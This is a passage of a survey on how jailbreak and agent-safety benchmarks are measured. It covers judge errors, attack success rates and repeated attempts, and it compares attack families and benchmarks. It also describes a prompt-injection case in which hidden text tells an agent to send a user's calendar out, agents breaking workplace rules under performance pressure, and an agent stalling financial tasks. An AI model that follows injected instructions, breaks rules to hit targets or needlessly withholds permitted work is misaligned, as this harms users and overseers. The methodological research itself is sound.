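A fair test should also give the unaltered request as many chances as the attack. Junjie Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 attacks about 50 chances per goal, but gave the unaltered requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same unaltered requests 50 times each, with its sampling set to produce very random answers, and achieved 83% of the goals. In Chu's comparison, the best attack reached 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison between their results is only approximate.

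### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even with comparable estimands, the judge can make mistakes. Let a be the true success rate, with one attempt per goal. Among the real successes, the judge correctly accepts a share called the *true positive rate* (TPR). Among the failures, which make up 1 − a of the answers, it wrongly accepts a share called the *false positive rate* (FPR). The ASR that testers should expect is the sum of the two groups:

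E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two imaginary systems that are equally vulnerable. The judge is also equally accurate on both, but makes different kinds of errors:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

For system B, for example, the expected ASR is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. System B looks 14 percentage points less safe, although the only difference is in how the judge reads its answers. Testers who know both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

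a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems, but people must label a sample of answers from each system, and from each attack if testers want to compare attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately in this way, but studies rarely do.

If the judge made the same errors on every system and attack, the ranking would stay correct as long as the TPR was higher than the FPR. The gaps would only shrink. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 answers. The last two columns below apply the formula to five of these judges:

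| Judge | FPR | Share of successes missed | Expected ASR if a = 10% | Expected ASR if a = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 64.2% | 9.1% | 67% | 78% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 33% | 57% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 12% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.6% | 5.5% | 20% | 53% |

With keyword rules, an attack that works five times as often as another appears only slightly better. But the ranking is still right.

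A judge's error rates vary with the answers it grades. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as their judge, and it found no successes in 100 goals for each of four combinations of attack and model. An FPR of 11.6% would have produced about 12 false successes each time. The judge evidently makes far fewer mistakes on these answers than on the 300 test answers, which included 100 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. The table therefore shows how large the errors can be, but its error rates can't be used to correct other results.

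Judging errors that differ between models can reverse their ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of goals with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. According to a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. Errors can also differ between attacks, because some attacks lead the model to give garbled answers, which judges may count as successes.

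More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time. With 392 attempts at each goal, an attack that never works will appear to achieve 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, of goals. An attack that really works on 1% of attempts would get the same score from a judge that makes no errors. A judge that is accurate enough for scoring single answers may therefore be useless when one success in hundreds of attempts is enough to count.

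### Are the requests harmful?

Success rates can also be high because some of the test requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

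They then checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time of the study. Complying would clearly violate the policy for one request and clearly not for two. The other seven were borderline. Several ask whether the model *can* help with a campaign, and a model that says yes and asks for details has produced no campaign material. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time in this category despite OpenAI's ban. The check covers one of 16 categories and relies on the critics' own reading of the policy, but it still casts doubt on that claim.

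Comparisons between categories have a similar problem. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if both sets of requests were random samples of what real users ask.

Other lists have different flaws. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of the 520 requests in the widely used AdvBench collection ask for nearly the same thing, and that another collection contains requests nobody could answer. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report finding answers with a search engine to half of the 20 AdvBench requests they tried. A model that answers one of these breaks its rules but gives the user little that wasn't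 already available.

### What three standard benchmarks fixed

In early 2024, three teams published benchmarks to make attack success rates comparable. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test setups in ten earlier papers. They also showed that, with the keyword judges those papers used, the length of the model's answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30%.

| Benchmark | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
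|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 goals, answers of 512 tokens, no randomness in answers, the judge | Which version of an attack represents it |
| JailbreakBench | 100 goals and 100 similar harmless requests, answers of 150 tokens by default, no randomness, the judge | How to program an attack, its settings and its number of attempts |
| StrongREJECT | 313 goals, the scoring instructions | The model that does the judging, the answer settings, the number of attempts |

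HarmBench uses separate goals for tuning and for the final test to prevent anyone from tuning an attack on the goals used for scoring. It also tested judges on unusual answers, such as random harmless paragraphs and answers that begin with a refusal but then comply with the request. JailbreakBench does not prescribe which attacks to use, because a good test of a defense may need an attack designed for that defense. It publishes the inputs that attacks produced so that others can check the results, and it forbids attacks from using its judge during their search.

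Some JailbreakBench results are hard to interpret because the benchmark does not set the number of attempts. Against the open chat model Vicuna, one attack succeeded on 89% of goals with an average of 2 queries to the model, and another succeeded on 80% with 256,000. The figure of 2 excludes queries used to prepare the attack. Chao and colleagues state this, but a reader of the leaderboard could easily miss it.

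HarmBench and StrongREJECT also define success differently. HarmBench counts any clear attempt to comply, even if the content is wrong, because Mazeika and colleagues want to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities. Souly and colleagues want to know how much the answer would help an attacker. Their judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing the answer is, on scales from 1 to 5 converted to 0 to 1:

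score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If a model complies and its answer has converted ratings of 0.5 and 0.25, the answer scores their average, 0.375. A refusal scores 0. A developer checking whether safety training holds might prefer HarmBench's definition, because a more capable model could give a good answer where today's model gives a bad one. Someone estimating how much harm a model could do now would prefer StrongREJECT's definition.

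Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, which came from four models and 17 attacks. Bias is the judge's average score minus the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rankings are of the attacks:

| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.82 |
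| StrongREJECT instructions with GPT-4o mini | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Keyword matching, which counts every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, tends to rank attacks in the wrong order. According to Souly and colleagues, this happens because attacks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. An attack can therefore be very good at preventing refusals and still produce mostly useless answers.

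The HarmBench classifier did well in Souly's test but had a false positive rate of 26.8% in JailbreakBench's. Many of the false positives were among the 100 harmless examples, which Souly's test did not include. A judge's accuracy thus depends on the answers it is given.

These benchmarks make scores comparable within each benchmark but not between them. The GCG attack has a success rate of 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on HarmBench and 3% on JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures for GCG mainly to harder goals and a more cautious judge.

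Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even complete standardization would not be enough to make ASRs comparable, because the same judge can make different errors on different models. They suspect this also explains the effect of answer length. Adding words to a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so if longer answers lower the ASR, the drop probably comes from errors in judging.

### Eight attacks and three judges

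Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much these choices still matter. They ran eight attacks on three open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with 50 AdvBench requests, and scored the results with three judges. One was keyword matching. Another was the classifier that Huang and colleagues had used. The strictest in its treatment of useless answers was Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, which followed the StrongREJECT instructions and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. These are the average rates over the three models:

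| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

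The translation family ranks first with two judges and last with the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers that the classifier's scoring program had selected for this attack on Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, so keyword matching counts it as a success. In 2024, Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack success rate of 43% for one translation attack on GPT-4 and got mostly empty or incoherent answers.

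The attack rankings under keyword matching and Qwen3-30B have a rank correlation of −0.46, close to the −0.39 between keyword matching and people in Souly's study. Without the translation family, the correlation is −0.18, so the two judges disagree about other attacks too. The classifier's ranking has a correlation of 0.77 with that of keyword matching, but the classifier is not simply a stricter version of keyword matching, since it counts no DeepInception attempts as successes.

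The number and arrangement of attempts can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, Nguyen and colleagues changed the procedure for two attacks:

| Attack | Original procedure | ASR | Changed procedure | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Five searches, up to 25 answers | 64% | One search, up to 5 answers | 16% |
| DeepInception | One answer | 32% | Five answers | 66% |

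Rewriting goes from leading by 32 percentage points to trailing by 50. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of answers, because rewriting was also cut from five starting points to one. Even when the number of answers is equal, rewriting needs extra calls to the model to revise and check its requests.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 100 times without any attack, at a common default level of randomness. None of the three judges had found a success with a single answer per request. With 100 answers per request, the ASR was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. The true figure was about 42%, based on an informal reading.

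This raises doubts about the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained by repeating unaltered requests. They used the same classifier and allowed even more random answers, so false positives may account for a good part of the 83%. Their argument that attacks should be compared with a baseline given the same number of attempts still holds, but the baseline's true success rate may be lower than 83%, which would make it easier to beat.

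The study covers only three small models, two of them from 2023, so its results may not apply to current commercial systems. Nguyen and colleagues report no significance tests, but if the 50 requests are treated as a random sample, the gaps of 32 and 50 points are about three and six standard errors, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain them. However, an attack that searches for a good input may do better or worse on a second run, and they did not repeat the full experiment to measure this variation.

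Nobody has validated the Qwen3-30B judge in this setting either. Souly's accuracy figures come from a different model given the same instructions. Qwen3-30B also generated the inputs for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under that judge and got the maximum score on all 50 requests with Vicuna. That high score is suspicious, although the same model guided PAIR, which ranked only sixth. The low score for translation is more believable because it fits the answers that people read.

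*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods with human labels. Five of the methods need a language model, and the study uses the same one for all five. This model has no safety training, because ordinary models sometimes refuse to judge harmful text. Using a single model makes the comparison of the judges' instructions fairer, but the results may not apply to the judges as their developers released them. The study also counts partial successes as successes, while Nguyen's threshold of 0.5 might exclude them.

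### Reporting many versions of an attack

Most attacks have settings, and a paper that reports only the best one hides how the others did. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose publishing the ASR of every tested configuration along with two summary figures. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) shows how far the best configuration is from the average:

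VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

*Union Coverage* is the share of goals that at least one configuration achieves. In the example with ten goals, VSM is (40 − 30)/40 = 0.25 and Union Coverage is 70%. Maple and colleagues calculated both for two attacks, using 100 goals from HarmBench and its classifier as the judge:

| Attack and model | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
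|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Maple and colleagues argue that the ASRs of other configurations matter too, because attackers can use several configurations instead of only the best one. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best configuration achieves 17% of goals but all of them together achieve 43%, so a developer who defends only against the best one will miss more than half of the vulnerable goals. Publishing the other results would take little extra work, since researchers usually have to run several configurations to find the best one.

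Under the proposal, both summary figures still depend on which configurations the researchers choose to include. Six of the 36 bijection configurations for Mistral-7B share one setting that works well, with ASRs from 49% to 81%. VSM is 0.19 for those six alone, compared with 0.80 for all 36. Adding useless configurations makes any attack look more erratic, so VSM is only comparable between attacks if someone fixes the list of configurations for both.

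Union Coverage grows with the number of attempts, as any success in 392 does. Maple and colleagues do not compare it with trying the best configuration 36 times, so part of the increase may come from repetition rather than variety. False positives could also add up, but there is some evidence against this. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 configurations had an ASR of 0%, so the judge accepted none of their 2,400 answers. Its false positive rate must be close to zero, at least for answers of that kind. The full table of results is therefore more useful than either summary, particularly if it shows which goals each configuration achieved.

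### What a single success proves

Red teaming began as a way to find weaknesses, not to measure them, and Anthropic has described it as a qualitative method that can come before quantitative tests. Finding a weakness doesn't require a success rate. If a model gives a person usable instructions for something its developer prohibits, the safeguard has failed for that request, however many attempts it took. Once someone has read the answer and confirmed that it is harmful, the judge's error rates don't matter, and the developer can start fixing the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and criticize only rates that people compare.

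One verified successful attack can't show that one model is safer than another, since testers can probably attack both successfully. It also can't show whether a new safeguard has helped, unless the safeguard was supposed to stop every attack. Developers and regulators still need attack success rates to choose between models or safeguards and to rank AI agents by safety.

Failed attempts prove much less than a successful one. If 100 independent attempts at a goal all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 392 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how the share of achieved goals grows with the number of attempts. This curve would also let readers compare two attacks at the same number of attempts, even if the original papers used different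 numbers.

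## Agent-safety benchmarks that rank the same models differently

A chatbot that complies with a harmful request can write a phishing email, but an *agent*, a language model connected to tools such as an email account or a payment system, can also send it. Agents also read web pages and messages while they work, so strangers can try to give them orders by putting instructions in that text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 benchmarks for such dangers that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. A company choosing a model for an agent may compare the candidates on only one of these benchmarks. In 2026, two teams tested whether another benchmark would lead to the same choice.

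### Five benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the model faces | What counts against it | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 110 harmful tasks with several steps, such as fraud, requested by the user | Carrying out the task | A language model with a human-written rubric |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 harmless tasks in which a tool returns text with an attacker's instruction | Calling the tool the attacker wants | Fixed rules |
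| AgentDojo | The same kind of attack in a simulated bank, travel agency, office and Slack workspace | Achieving the attacker's goal | A program that inspects the simulated accounts |
| ODCV-Bench | 40 workplace scenarios in which breaking a rule helps to meet a target | Breaking the rule | Several language models that rate severity |
| R-Judge | 569 records of what other agents did | Calling a safe record unsafe, or the reverse | Comparison with labels |

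InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In AgentDojo, a user might ask for a summary of unread emails, while hidden text tells the agent to send the user's calendar to an outside server (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). The original *AgentDojo* (2024) had 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, and *SecOPD* (2026) used a version with 949 task-attack pairs. AgentDojo reports how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. An agent can complete the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so a successful attack doesn't always make the agent less useful.

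ODCV-Bench tests agents without an attacker. In one version of each scenario, the instructions require a certain outcome. In the other, the agent is only under pressure from a performance target, and some models behave worse in this version.

A model can do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on another because they test different things. To refuse to help with fraud, it has to recognize that the request is harmful. The instruction in a prompt injection may look harmless, such as an order to forward a file, and the model fails by obeying the wrong person. R-Judge doesn't test the model's own actions.

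### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues ran 12 models on all of these benchmarks except R-Judge. They used 50 tasks from AgentHarm, 50 attacks from each of five parts of AgentDojo, 50 from InjecAgent, and every ODCV-Bench scenario in both versions. These are the percentages of unsafe results for seven of the models:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
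| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 | 97 | 0 | 30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the safest models on AgentHarm but have the worst possible score on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20 is the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. For the 11 models with complete results, Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement among rankings) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.10 (p = 0.94).

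For m rankings without ties, W can be converted into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings:

mean rho = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1) = (4 × 0.10 − 1) / 3 = −0.2

Four random rankings have an average rho of 0, which corresponds to a W of 0.25, so these four agreed slightly less than chance would predict. But the formula assumes no ties, and InjecAgent gives ten of the 11 models the same score. If tied models share a rank, the rounded published scores give a W of about 0.19 and an average rho of about −0.02, which still shows no overall agreement.

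Li and colleagues call the rankings "essentially unrelated" and consider this consistent with four independent kinds of safety, but the test is too weak to establish independence. With 11 models and four benchmarks, W is statistically significant only if it reaches about 0.46, which corresponds to an average rho of about 0.28. The test would therefore often miss a modest real agreement.

An average near zero can also hide positive and negative correlations that cancel out. In the published scores, rho is about 0.3 between AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but about −0.6 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. Li and colleagues report a p-value of 0.016 for the negative correlation, which is not significant after they correct for testing six pairs.

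Several of the rankings also contain little information. On InjecAgent, the only difference among the 11 models is that Grok failed one of 50 tests, even though Li and colleagues had already switched to a stronger form of the attack because most models scored close to zero on the ordinary one. On AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 failed two tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 failed three, so their order depends on a single task. Three models tie at 100% on AgentDojo. Rankings with this much noise and this many ties would correlate weakly even if all four benchmarks measured the same thing.

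### A column that may be upside down

The AgentDojo scores of 100% are also surprising because they mean that every attack on three of the most capable models succeeded, whereas other tests with AgentDojo have found much lower success rates. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports that attacks with a fixed goal succeeded at the first attempt in 0% to 2.2% of cases against models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. In *AutoDojo* (2026), AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro without additional defenses.

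Li and colleagues calculated their rate as 1 minus a value called "security". If that value already counted successful attacks, the subtraction reversed the scale, and the three models with 100% would have resisted every attack. The low rates elsewhere don't prove this, because they come from other models and perhaps from weaker attacks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a different injection test, includes two of the same models. Its attacks succeeded 9.5% to 12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the software around the model, and 58% to 59% of the time against GPT-5.4. These results fit poorly with a tie at either 100% or 0%, although DTap's attacks differ from AgentDojo's.

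Li and colleagues attribute the 100% scores to the models' ability, because very capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. They note that the ranking is similar across AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and office settings, with Kendall's tau between 0.76 and 0.92. That is good evidence that the ranking isn't noise, but a scale that ranked the safest models last would be just as consistent.

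If the direction of this column is reversed, W rises from 0.19 to about 0.56 (p about 0.01), and the four benchmarks agree more than expected by chance. Much of that agreement would come from Grok, which would then rank last on all four. Without Grok, the remaining models all tie on InjecAgent, and the agreement among the other three benchmarks is not significant (p about 0.17). Until someone checks the original results, the W of 0.10 is weak evidence that agent-safety benchmarks contradict one another.

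### Six differences in design

Li and colleagues propose six design choices that could explain why benchmarks disagree:

| Choice | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | User | Text from an attacker | Text from an attacker | Incentives |
| Realism | Sandbox | Container | Sandbox | Container |
| Tools | Fixed set | Fixed set | Fixed set | Open, including a command line |
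| Scoring | Rubric | Rules | Rules | Language models |
| What the scorer assesses | Outcome | Single action | Single action | Pattern of behavior |
| Usefulness | Not measured | Reported separately | Not measured | Reported separately |

These differences make disagreement plausible. For instance, even a badly behaved model can't do damage with a command line if it has no access to one. But the four benchmarks differ in too many ways to show which choice matters. AgentDojo and InjecAgent would be the best pair to compare because they differ in only two of the six choices, but nearly all the models tie on InjecAgent.

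The attack's goal can also change how models compare within one benchmark. *On Task, Off Track* also tested AgentDojo attacks whose goal was close to the user's task but incorrect. On the first attempt, these attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 13.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models had been practically tied on the fixed goals, at 0.7% and 0.8%.

Of the six choices, whether to measure usefulness may matter most, because an agent that never does anything would get a perfect score on most benchmarks that measure only safety. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 don't measure usefulness, 12 report safety and usefulness separately, three combine them, and one tests whether the agent refuses legitimate requests.

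In *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defense against prompt injection, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions. That count was accurate, but it partly reflected the agent's hesitation to act. According to the records, the agent had often put off financial transactions because it wanted more details. The instructions for the main experiments therefore told the agent that it had enough information to act.

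### A relationship that disappeared

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, took up the question in July with more models. They ran up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and R-Judge. Only five completed AgentDojo, which was too few for a useful comparison, but 18 completed the other three. These are some of the results, on scales where higher is safer:

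| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B scores best on AgentHarm, second worst on InjecAgent and worst on R-Judge *specificity*, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe.

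Across seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm scores had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing safe behavior and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, and a quarter of these groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated.

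The +0.02 is uncertain too. Leaving out all of one developer's models can move it to −0.22 or +0.39. The other two pairs had correlations of +0.30 (R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent) and −0.33 (InjecAgent and AgentHarm). When Wang and colleagues split the test items of a benchmark in half, both halves ranked the models almost identically, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain the disagreement between benchmarks, although each model ran only once.

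InjecAgent's scores also depend on how invalid output is counted, such as a tool call the software can't read. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output in only 116 of 300 tests. Its score is 32% if the invalid outputs are left out, 12% if they all count as successful attacks, and 74% if they all count as safe.

### A rule that always answers "unsafe"

R-Judge normally ranks models by *F1*, which combines two shares. *Recall* is the share of unsafe records that the model flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged records that really are unsafe:

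F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time flags all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply p, the share of records that are unsafe. Inserting both values gives

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, a proportion p of 0.527. A program that labels every record unsafe therefore gets an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p) = 1.054/1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

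Two models with nearly the same F1 would perform very differently as monitors. Llama-3.1-8B labels 96% of the safe records unsafe, and its other published scores imply that it also flags practically all the unsafe ones, which gives it an F1 of about 0.70. The F1 of o3-mini is 0.702, but it correctly labels 97% of the safe records and misses almost half of the unsafe ones. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity, separates the two models. It is 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.76 for o3-mini, and 0.5 for a model that gives every record the same label.

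The F1 score from always answering "unsafe" also depends on the share of unsafe records in the test set. It would be 0.95 if 90% of the records were unsafe, and 0.02 if only 1% were. An F1 score is hard to interpret without this baseline.

Judges of model answers should also be compared with a baseline that always gives the same answer. In a small pilot, Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, had a language model grade 54 outputs and compared its grades with his own. They matched in 67% to 98% of cases, depending on the question. But 46 of the 54 outputs complied with the policy being tested, so a judge that always answered "compliant" would have been right about compliance 85% of the time. The model's grades on whether an output posed a safety risk matched Reynolds's less often than a constant answer would have.

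### Two filters and the price of a mistake

Balanced accuracy helps detect a system that always gives the same answer, but it can still favor the wrong system for a particular job. Suppose a company can put one of two filters in front of an agent. Filter P misses 10% of unsafe requests and blocks 20% of harmless ones. Filter Q misses 30% of unsafe requests but blocks only 2% of harmless ones.

| Metric | Filter P | Filter Q |
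|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| F1 if 50% of requests are unsafe | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| F1 if 1% of requests are unsafe | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The filters have nearly the same balanced accuracy, and their ranking by F1 reverses when the share of unsafe requests changes. None of these metrics accounts for the consequences of a mistake.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe. Filter P misses 10 of them and wrongly blocks 1,980 harmless requests, while filter Q misses 30 and wrongly blocks 198. Choosing P prevents 20 misses but adds 1,782 wrong blocks, or about 89 for each miss prevented. P is better only if a miss is more than about 89 times as bad as a wrong block.

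In general, let p be the share of unsafe requests and c the cost of a miss, measured in wrong blocks. P is better if its advantage on unsafe requests outweighs its disadvantage on harmless ones:

0.20 × p × c > 0.18 × (1 − p), or c > 0.9 × (1 − p) / p

If half the requests are unsafe, as in a typical test set, the threshold falls to 0.9. P is then the better choice even if a miss is slightly less harmful than a wrong block.

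A bank whose agent can transfer money may well consider a miss thousands of times worse than a false alarm and choose P, while a shop whose agent answers questions about opening hours should probably choose Q. Both can use the same test results if the benchmark publishes both error rates, not just a combined score.

*AutoDojo* reports that a filter called PIGuard lowered the standard attack's success rate against DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to 0%, but also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. If 1,000 of 100,000 tasks contained such an attack, fewer than 100 of the attacks would succeed without the filter. The filter would prevent those but cause about 35,000 tasks to fail, so it would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least 350 times as much harm as a failed task. A table that listed only attack success rates would still rank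 the filter first. Attacks generated by AutoDojo succeeded 8.2% of the time even with the filter in place.

### One name for different quantities

Two benchmarks can also use the same name for different measurements. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, cataloged 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026, including how each defines its metrics. "Safety score" has at least three meanings:

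- In NESSiE, it measures whether the model keeps forbidden information to itself.
- In CASTLE, it is an average, with equal weights, of how safe answers are for particular users.
- In MedSafetyBench, it is a weighted score for medical safety.

The formula for F1 varies less, but benchmarks apply it to very different things. WildGuardMix and GuardEval both report F1, but GuardEval averages it over several categories. MiniCheck calculates it for individual factual claims rather than for harmful content. Refusal rates are even easier to misread, because a high rate is bad on over-refusal benchmarks such as OR-Bench.

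Attack success rate has the same problem because some benchmarks count every success and others count only distinct strategies. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 agent benchmarks, 12 of which use attack success rate or a close variant as their main metric, so readers are likely to compare numbers that have little in common. Solanke's examples show that such confusion can happen, but he did not count all the cases in the catalog, so they don't show how common it is.

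### Answers that are neither safe nor harmful

Some benchmarks give half a point for an answer that neither refuses nor causes harm. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) examined how much this matters for small models by testing 26 models with up to 4 billion parameters on five benchmarks. These models answered questions rather than acting as agents, but the scoring problem also applies to agents that fail halfway through a task. Four of the benchmarks contain unsafe requests (AirBench, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests), and the fifth, BBQ, tests for social bias. The model that did best varied by benchmark. Gemma 2-2B did well on HarmBench, AirBench and BBQ, while a Llama 3.2 model led on Simple Safety Tests.

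In the four sets with unsafe requests, a harmful answer scores 0, a safe one 1, and an unclear one 0.5. Suppose model X refuses half of the requests and gives harmful answers to the other half. Model Y refuses 20%, gives harmful answers to 20%, and gives unclear answers to the other 60%. Both average 0.5. If unclear answers counted as safe, X would still score 0.5 but Y would score 0.8 and rank above it. If they counted as harmful, Y would score 0.2 and rank below X, whose score would again be 0.5.

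Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with unclear answers worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and with unclear answers left out. For 16 of the models, they measured how far each model's rank moved between its best and worst place:

| Test set | Unclear answers | Average movement in rank |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 55% | 7.44 places |
| Simple Safety Tests | 6% | 0.75 places |

With a different language model as the judge, models moved 4.50 places on HarmBench and 1.19 on Simple Safety Tests. The models' answers stayed the same, so a difference in the kind of risk tested can't explain the changes in rank. Simple Safety Tests has only 100 short, obviously unsafe requests, so its stable ranking may not carry over to harder cases.

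### Safety and general capability

Unclear answers were more common when the text was less fluent or less relevant to the request, and when the model had no training in following instructions. Shaik and colleagues conclude that the scores partly measure whether a model can write a coherent answer. Wang and colleagues cite *Safetywashing* (2024) for a related finding, that apparent progress in safety can be hard to separate from general capability. If so, a company could claim that its new model is safer when it is mainly more capable.

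A model's lack of ability can raise or lower its safety score, depending on the benchmark. AgentHarm counts an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails as safe, which may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B ranked first there. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect. After additional training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered even dangerous requests with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

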